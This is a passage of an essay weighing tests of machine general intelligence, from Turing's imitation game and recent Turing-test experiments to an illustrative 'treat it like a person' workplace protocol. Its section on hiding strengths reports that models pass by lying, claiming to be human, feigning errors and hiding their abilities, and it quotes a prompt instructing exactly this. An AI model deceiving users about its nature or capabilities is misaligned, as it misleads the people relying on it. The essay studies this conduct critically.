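Testing the whole system answers the objection about tines, but lists still penalise minds, including some human ones, that lack certain human senses or cultural knowledge. A highly educated woman blind from birth would lose ten points for visual processing and four for visual working memory, so she could score at most 86% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Nobody would conclude that her intelligence was less than general. The intelligent creature with a foreign way of life would do worse, since the questions cover English spelling and American history. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are tied to English and to particular cultures, and suggest adapting them. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

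Translating the questions would help the creature with spelling and history, and a version without pictures would help the blind woman. But the examiner would have to decide beforehand which differences don't matter, and nobody would know that for a sufficiently strange mind. A capability list is therefore better at confirming general intelligence than at ruling it out. A system that could do everything on a broad, fresh and well-guarded list would have a strong claim to be an AGI, while one that failed a single domain might lack something essential to intelligence or only something inessential, such as sight.

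## Tests by conversation, from Turing to 2026

A capability list requires choosing the questions, or at least the kinds of question, in advance, whereas an examiner in a conversation can choose each question after hearing the last answer. The best-known test of machine intelligence is still the conversational one that Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

### The imitation game

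Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaces it with a game. He argues that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he considers absurd.

Turing's game starts with an interrogator in a separate room from a man and a woman. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. They type their replies so that their voices don't identify them. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man. Most people who have run the game since have used a simpler version, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human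 of either sex.

Typing also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw little point in covering a thinking machine in artificial skin to make it more human, and he did not want to penalise it for its looks. The judge can still ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In Turing's sample exchange, the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds checkmate in one move, and takes half a minute to give the sum as 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy didn't expose it.

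The judge can also follow up on an answer. Turing compares this to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a witness why the witness's sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness explains that the phrase means a typical one. The exam program from the five test cases could recite a stored sonnet, but it would fail at the first of these questions.

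Losing Turing's imitation game proves little about whether a machine can think, though winning can count in its favour. Turing acknowledged that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it could not pass for human, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well.

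### From a forecast to a pass mark

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He expected this to take about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. He also thought that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

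Organisers of later contests treated the first of these forecasts as a rule. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that Turing set no pass mark, although later interpretations often let a machine pass if no more than about two-thirds or 70% of judges identify it. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed at an event at the Royal Society in London. It convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). Judges who compare one machine with one human and cannot tell them apart will be wrong half the time, so a machine that fools only a third of judges is still recognisable.

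The five-minute limit comes from the same forecast, and the game itself has no time limit. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, also a mathematical logician, said Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently. That may be why Turing left so many details open.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gave the first strong evidence that a machine could pass. Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026. They tested two groups of participants, 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). They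 randomly assigned each participant to be a judge or a human witness. Each judge chatted with a human witness and an AI at the same time on a split screen. After five minutes, the judge said which was the human, how confident they were, and why.

The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that replies with stock phrases and pieces of the other person's messages. Jones and Bergen wrote two prompts, or sets of instructions, for the language models. In the short one, they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the persona prompt, they told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human, including in a later replication with 15-minute conversations.

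| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not reported |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not reported |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |

Judges had to choose which of two witnesses was human. When GPT-4.5 used its persona, they chose it 73% of the time and the real person 27% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because judges would be guessing. The higher score means that the model fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the ordinary adults it played against did.

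Although they could raise any subject, most judges made small talk, asking about daily activities, opinions and emotional experiences. They tended to think a witness was human if it made small typing errors, didn't know something, or answered directly and informally. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about their campus.

The scores therefore depend on much more than intelligence. ELIZA has hardly any, yet judges picked it as the human about as often as they picked GPT-4o, which can write programs and explain chemistry. Adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. The people who wrote the prompt deserve some of the credit for passing, much as the harness accounts for part of an ARC-AGI-3 score. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring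 humanlikeness".

### More time, another language and speech

The 15-minute replication used 205 new participants from Prolific. The extra ten minutes did not help them against LLaMa, which scored 56% again. GPT-5 scored 59%, lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, but the models and judges were different, so the drop does not show that the extra time helped the judges.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe running the game in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Thirty-six people completed the experiment, and each game lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In each round, the judge asked an anonymous human and ChatGPT 5.2 a question, then compared the two answers. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3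 were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. A small experiment can meet that criterion more easily, and with only 36 verdicts, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. The 178 rounds are better evidence for a pass, because the judges were right in 66, wrong in 70 and undecided in 42. But the judges asked only about five questions each, even though the games were long.

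In 23 rounds, the judge cited colloquial language as the reason for thinking a witness was human. These judges were right in two rounds and wrong in 15, because the colloquial answer usually came from the machine. Judges who relied on what they knew about language models, or on signs of a personal life, were right more often than wrong.

ChatGPT also wrote its own persona. Bergen had said that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT, asked it to suggest a prompt, and used its suggestion, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. That instruction may have helped by removing a possible clue, but the model had worked out most of what it needed to do for itself.

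Machines do much worse when judges can hear them. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of systems that converse aloud, reports that listeners judged the best system to be human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for human speakers. Turing deliberately excluded voices, so this is weak evidence about intelligence, but it does show that passing in text doesn't carry over to speech.

### The Chinese room

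The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could pass any such test and still understand nothing. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters with those in the book, follows the rules and passes other characters out. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he does not understand a word. A computer following the same rules does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

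One reply is that Searle is only part of the room, and that the whole system, including the book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would contain two systems, one of which understood Chinese although the English speaker had no access to it. Both sides agree on everything the room does, so no conversation with it could settle the dispute.

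Another reply is that the room's symbols are not connected to anything. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and hands, its word for "hamburger" could be linked to actual hamburgers. Searle thought the camera signals would only be more symbols for him to look up. Even so, a program trained only on text lacks the link between words and things that a person has.

Turing had answered an earlier version of the objection. In 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks either, and that we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". But we also have a reason to believe that other people think, since they have brains like ours and grew up as we did, and this reason doesn't apply to machines.

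How much the Chinese room matters for AGI depends on the definition. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program with its own thoughts and feelings, and Searle's argument, if it works, shows that no conversation could prove a program has them. Gubrud wanted a machine that could do the work. If the room answered every question as well as a knowledgeable Chinese speaker, it could do a great deal of work, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese.

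### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could behave intelligently without having any intelligence. He imagined an hour-long test for which an enormous team of programmers had written down every sensible conversation that two people could type in that time. The machine finds a conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and sends the next line from it. It would pass the test, but Block argued that all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers', and he compared the machine's own intelligence to a toaster's.

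The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge could choose from just 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, far fewer than a real judge could, there would be 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible sequences of messages over ten turns. Over 20 turns there would be 10^60, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

Block accepted that the machine was impractical but thought this was irrelevant to his argument. If we can describe a machine that behaves intelligently but is not intelligent, then "intelligent" cannot just mean "behaves intelligently". He is right about the meaning of the word, but judges use the test as evidence about real machines, and for those the size of the table matters. A machine of realistic size that does well in a long, unpredictable conversation must work out most of its answers from something much more compact than a table.

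That reply is weaker for short and predictable conversations. If most judges ask how your day was and what music you like, a modest stock of answers can cover much of the conversation. ELIZA fooled about a quarter of its judges with far less. Segersven and Henttonen argue that objections of this kind underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. This fairly answers anyone who calls passing mere mimicry, but it doesn't answer Block or Searle, who both grant the machine perfect competence and ask what underlies it.

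### French's objection

In 1990, Robert French argued that the Turing test is too hard because it tests for human intelligence in particular rather than intelligence in general. He imagined an island whose people have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They decide that a machine can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail this test, even though they can fly.

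French also thought that only something that had lived as a human could pass against a careful judge. People pick up many associations without noticing, and most will agree, for example, that "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear better than a glamorous film star. A judge could collect such ratings from many people before the test, then ask both witnesses for theirs and see whose were closer to the human average.

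Language models have weakened this second claim. They learn from text by people who have those associations, so they can acquire many of them without a childhood. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people on tasks that include word association, which comes close to what French had in mind. It reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, and a narrowing gap between people and machines across language and vision.

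Some evidence also supports French. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier experiment in which rock climbers were the judges. The model got the facts and slang of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, both of which climbers learn by climbing. A later model might learn to describe them from climbers' memoirs, so this is a gap in what one model had learned, not proof that a body is necessary.

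French's first claim, which Pennachin and Goertzel shared, stands whatever the models can do. Turing had conceded as much.

### Hiding strengths and feigning faults

A machine fails a conversation test if it answers like a machine, even if its answers are better than a person's. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of research comparing brains with artificial neural networks, notes that ChatGPT can be identified as a machine because it replies too quickly and makes too few spelling errors. To pass, it has to slow down, misspell words, and pretend not to know things.

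Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish experiment instructed the model to say it was human if anyone asked. It also stated that the model's aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful", that it could forget details and dodge questions, and that it should avoid understanding everything too quickly.

To imitate human weakness well, a machine needs a good idea of what people know and what they get wrong, but the test rewards this one ability over many others. The test also cannot measure ability above the human level. If a new model could prove theorems that its predecessor could not, it would have to hide the improvement to pass as human, and the two would score the same.

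The result also depends on what the judges expect. *Beyond the Turing Test* points out that a casual examiner often relies on a single trait that no computer is supposed to have. The Finnish judges did this with slang. As people learn what machines can imitate, the same machine may fail a test it would have passed a year earlier.

### Long and adversarial tests

The usual remedy is to use longer tests and better judges. A trick that works for five minutes of small talk may not work for two hours, because the judge has time to return to an earlier answer, or to teach the witness something new and ask about it later. The woman who cannot form new memories would easily pass a five-minute test but might fail a two-hour one.

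The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and the human witnesses must all be experts on AI and how it fails, and all of them must try to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. This threshold is lenient, although the other conditions are strict. With five human witnesses, half the judges would only have to rate the machine more human than one witness. A judge who ranked all six at random would place the machine above at least one person five times out of six.

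There is little evidence yet on whether such conditions would catch today's models. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real group chats from generated ones, found no significant effect of conversation length. Expertise may help more than time does. In the Finnish experiment, judgements were most accurate when questions drew on knowledge of how language models work, though this finding rests on only 24 rounds and could be due to chance.

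### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. The winner will choose a charity to receive the money. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules.

A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third whom both accept, chooses three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. The witnesses may not use machine intelligence to help them. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. All four candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

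1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

For example, suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, so its median rank is 3. If the three people's median ranks are 4, 2 and 1, the computer meets the second condition because it beats two of them. The second condition matters because a judge who is unsure might call all four candidates human, but ranking them requires the judge to compare them.

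Luck still plays a part with so few judges. Imagine a computer that nobody can tell from a person, so that each judge picks one of the four at random as the machine. Each judge then has a 75% chance of calling the computer human. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 84%

So even a perfect imitator would fail the first condition about one time in six. The rules require at least three trials in a session, which would reduce the role of luck, but they don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

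None of the experiments so far comes close to these conditions. Jones and Bergen's longest conversations lasted 15 minutes, with two witnesses and judges from the general public. Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he was unimpressed by Eugene Goostman and published a transcript to show why. On Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, using the bet's version of the test, and forecasters put the chance at 85%.

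If Kurzweil wins, the result will be much harder to dismiss than a five-minute pass. Prepared answers and a few typing errors would not get a computer through two hours with each of three judges. But the computer will still have to invent a life story and hide whatever it does better than people, and more skilled judges would only force it to hide those abilities more thoroughly. The rules could keep the long, open conversation without requiring the computer to pose as a person, as Ng's Turing-AGI Test does for work. The judge would know from the start which candidate was the machine, and would have to decide something other than whether it was human.

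## What the "treat it like a person" test asks of a machine

A judge who already knows which candidate is the machine can find out whether she can deal with it as she deals with other people. The person test makes this the criterion for AGI. It holds that a system is generally intelligent to the degree that the ordinary ways of dealing with a person work with it, over time and without special workarounds. These include explaining, asking, correcting, changing the subject, delegating and relying on a promise.

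The "treat it like a person" test is an informal proposal with no official rules or pass mark. A similar idea comes up in online arguments about AGI, where people describe a general mind as one that can play chess, talk about chess, get bored of it and change the subject, while Deep Blue could only play. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar suggestion in 1970, when he listed playing office politics, telling a joke and having a fight among the things a generally intelligent machine would do.

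The person test doesn't require any particular skill, such as chess. An adult who never learned chess can still pass, because somebody can teach her.

### What counts as success

| Way of dealing | It succeeds if the system... |
|---|---|
| Explaining | can use what it heard, including in a case the explanation didn't mention |
| Asking | answers the question the person meant, or admits that it doesn't know |
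| Correcting | stops making the mistake, next week as well as today |
| Changing the subject | follows to the new subject and can return to the old one |
| Delegating | finishes the task without supervision at every step, and asks when it needs to |
| Relying on a promise | does what it agreed to do, or gives warning in time |

The phrase "to the degree that" makes the result a matter of degree. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues similarly think that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People also differ by degree, as some coworkers need two explanations and some forget half their promises.

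The phrase "over time" matters most for corrections and promises, because nobody can judge them on the day they are made. If a system apologises for a mistake and later repeats it, it has not accepted the correction in any useful sense.

"Without special workarounds" rules out help that people don't normally need. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, give the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Engineers would have had to reprogram much of it before it could work in healthcare or a call centre. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. An employer who moves a clerk to another department only has to explain the new work.

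### Predictive, practical and moral readings

"Treat it like a person" can mean at least three things. On the predictive reading, people can predict the system's behavior well by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. On the practical reading, people can cooperate with it as they would with a person. On the moral reading, people owe it what they owe a person, such as not harming it without good reason. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

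The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the predictive approach the intentional stance, and one of his examples was a chess computer. In principle, an opponent could predict its next move from physics, by following the current through every circuit, or from its design, by working through the program, but both would take far too long during a game. The opponent can predict the move much faster by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Only the predictive reading of the test holds for a chess computer, because nobody can explain a new task to it or rely on its promise, and few people would think they had wronged it by switching it off mid-game.

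Dennett thought that something really does have beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He was willing to treat even a thermostat this way, as something that "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. A definition of AGI based on such predictions would therefore also have to require that they work across many subjects.

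A participant in Consciousness Online, a web conference for philosophers, imagined a robot that mostly illustrates the practical reading. The robot feels nothing, but it converses well and matches its actions to its words throughout its long existence. It has done the participant's shopping for years, and it knows the bus schedules and which products are reliable. Its reports are true, such as when it says it has connected the new speakers. If only beings with feelings have moral claims on us, the robot has none, however well we cooperate with it.

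This robot is also easy to predict, but suppose that between errands it carries the same chair up and down the stairs for hours, and no belief or goal that anyone can think of accounts for this. The intentional stance would then fail for most of the day, though the robot would still deliver the shopping. Relying on the robot can't be fully separated from predicting it, because relying on a promise means predicting that the robot will keep it.

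The moral reading can apply when the other readings don't, as with a patient in a coma. Her doctors still owe her what they owe any person, even though they can't ask her anything or delegate anything to her, and the beliefs and goals she had before don't predict what her body will do next.

The full statement of the test expresses the practical reading, which is also the most useful one for defining AGI. Under the moral reading, whether a machine is an AGI would depend on whether it has feelings, or on whatever else gives a being moral claims. A month of successful cooperation would not provide the evidence needed to decide that.

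### A test without pretending

The person test lets a machine say that it is a machine, whereas Turing's imitation game requires it to pass for a human. If a colleague asks what it did at the weekend, it can answer that it is a program and doesn't have weekends. It can also add up a column of figures instantly, since being good at arithmetic is no problem in a colleague.

This answers the complaint that Turing's test rewards deception. AGI researchers were already making that complaint at a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, according to the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Harnad (2014) made a related point in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, after reports that a chatbot had passed the test. He argued that Turing's idea was to explain what the mind does, which would take a system that could do everything a person with a mind can do, for a lifetime, not just fool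 people for a few minutes.

The intelligent creature with a foreign way of life can also pass, as long as we can find a way to talk with it. It could tell us about its strange body instead of hiding it. An interpreter would not count as a special workaround, because people use interpreters with each other. A pack of tines could also pass, as could the hypothetical artificial version in *A bad definition of AGI*, because people would deal with the pack as a whole.

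Turing hid the machine so that the judge would not hold its looks against it. In the "treat it like a person" test, the user knows she is dealing with a machine, which can bias her judgment. She may be too harsh and treat every mistake as proof that it understands nothing, or too generous and quietly do much of its work herself. A serious version of the test therefore needs written records and someone else to judge them.

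### Tests drawn from ordinary life

Several other tests put a machine into situations that people handle every day. The coffee test, usually credited to Steve Wozniak, began when he said in an interview that he doubted any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in the 2009 workshop turned the remark into a test. Wozniak has since treated it as a challenge. Assembly Magazine reports that he wanted someone, perhaps a 15-year-old inventor, to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house.

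The workshop's version begins at the front door of a typical home. The robot has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot then has to find the kitchen, coffee and equipment, make the coffee to her taste, and serve it in another room. It can ask her questions, and will have to, but nobody may help it physically. The Foresight Institute emphasises that the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different ones.

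Much of this is a small version of the person test, with explaining, asking and delegating all in one visit. Retellings tend to drop these exchanges. In a 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the machine only has to find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and push the right buttons. That version has no householder, so the machine doesn't have to learn how anyone likes their coffee.

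The shorter version makes success look closer than it is. Wikipedia's 2026 article describes the test as "substantially approached". It cites Figure 01, a humanoid robot that learned in January 2024 to operate a Keurig coffee machine from video demonstrations, and a robotic arm from the University of Edinburgh that follows verbal instructions. But the Keurig robot did only a small part of the original task, because it didn't have to search a stranger's cupboards or find out what she wanted.

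Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That may have been true in 2012, but a company that can now collect thousands of hours of coffee-making data might train a robot to make coffee and do little else. A householder could easily discover this by asking the robot to do a different chore, such as feeding the cat.

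Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to earn a university degree, which takes years instead of minutes. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) considered graduation from elementary school or university a relatively straightforward sign of human-level AGI, but thought it much harder to agree on how to measure partial progress.

In 2017, Bina48, a robot modelled on a woman called Bina Aspen, completed a course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. According to an Inside Higher Ed article reposted on Waldo Lydecker's Journal (2017), Bina48 joined class discussions, gave a presentation with a student partner and debated students from another institution. The education writer Stephen Downes adds that it received a certificate of participation, which is well short of a degree. These activities are the right kind for a person test,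 but it is easy to take part in a discussion badly, and the certificate doesn't distinguish a good student from one who only attended.

Adams and colleagues proposed a version that would measure more. A virtual student appears on a big screen in a real high-school classroom and studies the same material as everyone else. Examiners assess its academic progress and how it solves problems, survey its classmates about its social behavior, and check whether its presence affects how much the classmates learn. However, the proposal lets staff do speech recognition and similar jobs for the machine if necessary, without the students' knowledge. This is reasonable for studying reasoning separately from hearing, but in a person test it would be a workaround, because the students would be dealing with a machine and a team of people.

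The Tong test, which researchers proposed in 2023, takes its name from the Chinese word for "general". NeuroLogica Blog's *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) describes it as a set of features that an AGI would have to demonstrate in an environment designed for the purpose, more than an exact procedure. There are five:

- It can handle an unlimited range of tasks, so that from "clean this space" it works out what needs doing in whatever room it finds.
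- It has values of its own and understands the physical and social rules around it.
- It sets itself tasks on the basis of those values.
- It understands cause and effect, and might use a long stick to knock something off a high shelf.
- It has a body, physical or virtual, through which it acts on other things.

One example is a cleaning robot that finds a $100 bill. A machine that only follows a routine might throw it away, whereas a person would recognise its value and put it aside. Anyone who delegates cleaning relies on this sort of judgement, and the person test would cover it too. No examiner can check every possible task, so both tests have to rely on a varied sample and surprises like the bill.

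The person test differs in leaving out the body and the machine's own values. We deal with many people entirely by phone or email, and a colleague who never starts a project of her own can still do excellent work on ours. NeuroLogica Blog would add theory of mind, the understanding that others have thoughts and feelings of their own. Adams and colleagues include a standard test of this. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The machine has to say where Sam will think the ball is. The person test has no separate item for this ability, but a machine without it would often explain things badly, because it couldn't tell what the listener already knew.

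The blog also warns that a narrow AI could pass any test of this kind if it were powerful enough and trained on enough data, so examiners need to know something about how the system works. The practical reading of the person test does not require that knowledge. A machine that cooperated well for years on whatever came up would be hard to call narrow, though it might have no feelings.

### A month of shared tasks

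Since the person test has no official procedure, the following protocol is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A woman who runs a community theatre needs a remote assistant for two productions of similar size. She works with a machine on one for 20 working days, and with a human newcomer on the other for another 20. The newcomer, who serves as the control, is an ordinary adult who has never worked in a theatre, because the test compares the machine with people in general. She knows which assistant is the machine, and deals with both by text and phone.

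On each day, she logs one example of each of the six ways of dealing, which makes 120 entries per assistant. An entry records what she asked or said, what would count as success, what happened, and any help she gave. She writes down the criterion for success before she knows the result. Some of the entries might be:

- **Explaining.** On day 2, she mentions that wheelchair users come in by the side door, which the caretaker locks at six. On day 15, she asks for a plan for opening night. It succeeds only if it has someone unlock the door.
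- **Correcting.** On day 4, she corrects the spelling of an actor's name. The name has to be right in the programme that the assistant drafts on day 11.
- **Changing the subject.** On day 8, halfway through the budget, she asks how to word a note to a volunteer whose father has died. Then she goes back to the budget.
- **Relying on a promise.** On day 9, the assistant agrees to call the van company on day 12. Nobody reminds it.

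Help counts as a workaround if a competent newcomer would not need it. Examples include rewriting every request in a special format, pasting in last week's messages each morning, and calling an engineer to change the system. Repeating an unclear request once is normal and does not count. An interaction that succeeds only because of a workaround counts as a failure.

The test allows an assistant to make and consult its own notes without help, just as a person may. A woman who cannot form new memories could use her own diary, but relying on her husband to brief her every morning would be a workaround. Likewise, memory built into a machine's harness, the software around the model, counts as part of the assistant unless the user has to manage it, which would make it a workaround.

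Two observers, working separately, then read both logs and mark each dealing as a success or a failure. An assistant editor has already removed the names and any remarks that reveal which log is the machine's, although the observers may still be able to tell from the style. Suppose observer A marks 90 of the machine's 120 dealings as successes and observer B marks 87. They agree on 81 successes and 24 failures, which is 105 of the 120 dealings, or 87.5%.

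That sounds high, but two observers who accept most dealings will often agree by luck. If they had handed out the same numbers of successes and failures at random, their expected agreement would have been

(90/120 × 87/120) + (30/120 × 33/120) = 61.25%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when observers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree:

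κ = (0.875 − 0.6125) ÷ (1 − 0.6125) ≈ 0.68

The observers agree fairly well but dispute 15 dealings, perhaps because A treats a reminder as an ordinary nudge and B treats it as a workaround. They can write a clearer rule for the next trial, but changing these verdicts afterwards would make it too easy to reach the result they expected. They should report that the machine succeeded in between 81 dealings, which both observers accepted, and 96, which at least one accepted.

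The table compares the two assistants, counting only successes that both observers accepted.

| Way of dealing (20 of each) | Machine | Human newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18 | 17 |
| Asking | 19 | 17 |
| Correcting | 9 | 16 |
| Changing the subject | 19 | 19 |
| Delegating | 11 | 17 |
| Relying on a promise | 5 | 16 |
| **Total** | **81** | **102** |

The newcomer also fails 18 times, so he would not have passed a test that required perfection either. The machine's total is about four-fifths of his, but the organiser would find that the difference depends on the task. She could treat the machine as she treats him for questions and explanations, but not for anything that had to happen next week without a reminder.

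One newcomer may be unusually reliable or careless, so a real trial would need perhaps ten newcomers and several organisers. It would also need more than 20 dealings of each kind, because a small difference, such as the machine's lead of 18 to 17 in explaining, could easily be luck. The larger gap in promises kept, five by the machine and 16 by the newcomer, is almost certainly not luck.

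## Whether the person test is a good test: the argument, premise by premise

Suppose a later machine did as well as the human newcomer in all six ways of dealing, first at the theatre and then in a dozen other workplaces. Someone could accept every entry in the logs and still deny that the machine was generally intelligent. The argument against that denial has three premises:

1. People ascribe general intelligence to one another because of open-ended dealings, not because of scores on a list.
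2. Lasting success in such dealings takes abilities that no list foresees.
3. Evidence that counts for a person should count equally for a machine.

If all three premises hold, a machine that passes the person test is generally intelligent. Chen and his colleagues reason similarly in a passage that Daily Nous quotes. They point out that we don't look inside other people's heads to check for understanding, and they want the same rule for machines. They also write that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates. The same caution applies here because Block's lookup machine would pass any test of behaviour. A pass can therefore make general intelligence very likely but cannot guarantee it.

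### Shared biology and other minds

Most people assume that a stranger on the bus is generally intelligent before they have had any dealings with her. They can see that she is a human adult, and nearly every human adult they have met could learn, plan and hold a conversation. So dealings are at best part of the reason we credit one another with general intelligence.

Philosophers call a more radical form of this question the problem of other minds: how can anyone know that other beings have thoughts and feelings at all? John Stuart Mill's 1865 answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, is that I can infer other people's feelings because they have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings. A machine that passed the person test would behave like us but would not have a body like ours.

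Under Turing's "polite convention", people assume that everyone else thinks. Given Mill's first reason, someone could assume this about her neighbour and still doubt that the machine thinks, because only the neighbour has a body and brain like hers.

The philosopher Alec Hyslop warns against inferring similar causes from similar effects, since two bodies may behave alike for different reasons. We can instead reason from causes to effects. If states of my brain cause my thoughts, similar states of your brain should cause similar thoughts in you. A computer chip is too unlike a brain for this argument to apply.

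Another approach is to infer minds the way physicists infer electrons, which nobody sees but which best explain the observations. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that other people's mental states likewise best explain their behaviour, and that the alternatives, such as God working everyone like puppets, are implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reasoning can extend to other species, because it doesn't require them to resemble us. It could extend to machines too, but the rival explanations are more plausible there, because we know that engineers trained the machine to give good answers, while we have no evidence that anyone controls what other people do.

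All of this concerns whether another being has a mind. General intelligence is easier to check because it is largely a matter of what someone can do, and having human biology is less conclusive evidence of it. A patient with a severe brain injury still has a human brain, but her doctors find out whether she can learn and reason by explaining things to her, asking her questions and watching what she does. If the results are bad enough, they stop presuming that she has general intelligence, as they would presume of a stranger. Nobody starts with that presumption about a machine, so it needs a longer and more varied record before anyone should be equally confident about it.

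### Abilities that a list would miss

On the afternoon of opening night, a theatre's caretaker calls in sick. A good assistant then does something that nobody would have put on a list of abilities. The assistant remembers that someone has to unlock the side door for wheelchair users, realises that the caretaker won't be there to do it, works out who else has a key, and decides that this is worth interrupting a rehearsal for.

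A psychologist could still sort it afterwards into memory, reasoning and social cognition, all among DeepMind's ten faculties. So the claim that success takes abilities no list names in advance is too strong. A list can name the abilities, but not the occasions for using them or the combinations each occasion calls for. If an examiner asked what happens to wheelchair users when the side door is locked, a machine might answer correctly, yet never raise the question on its own. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about using abilities unprompted.

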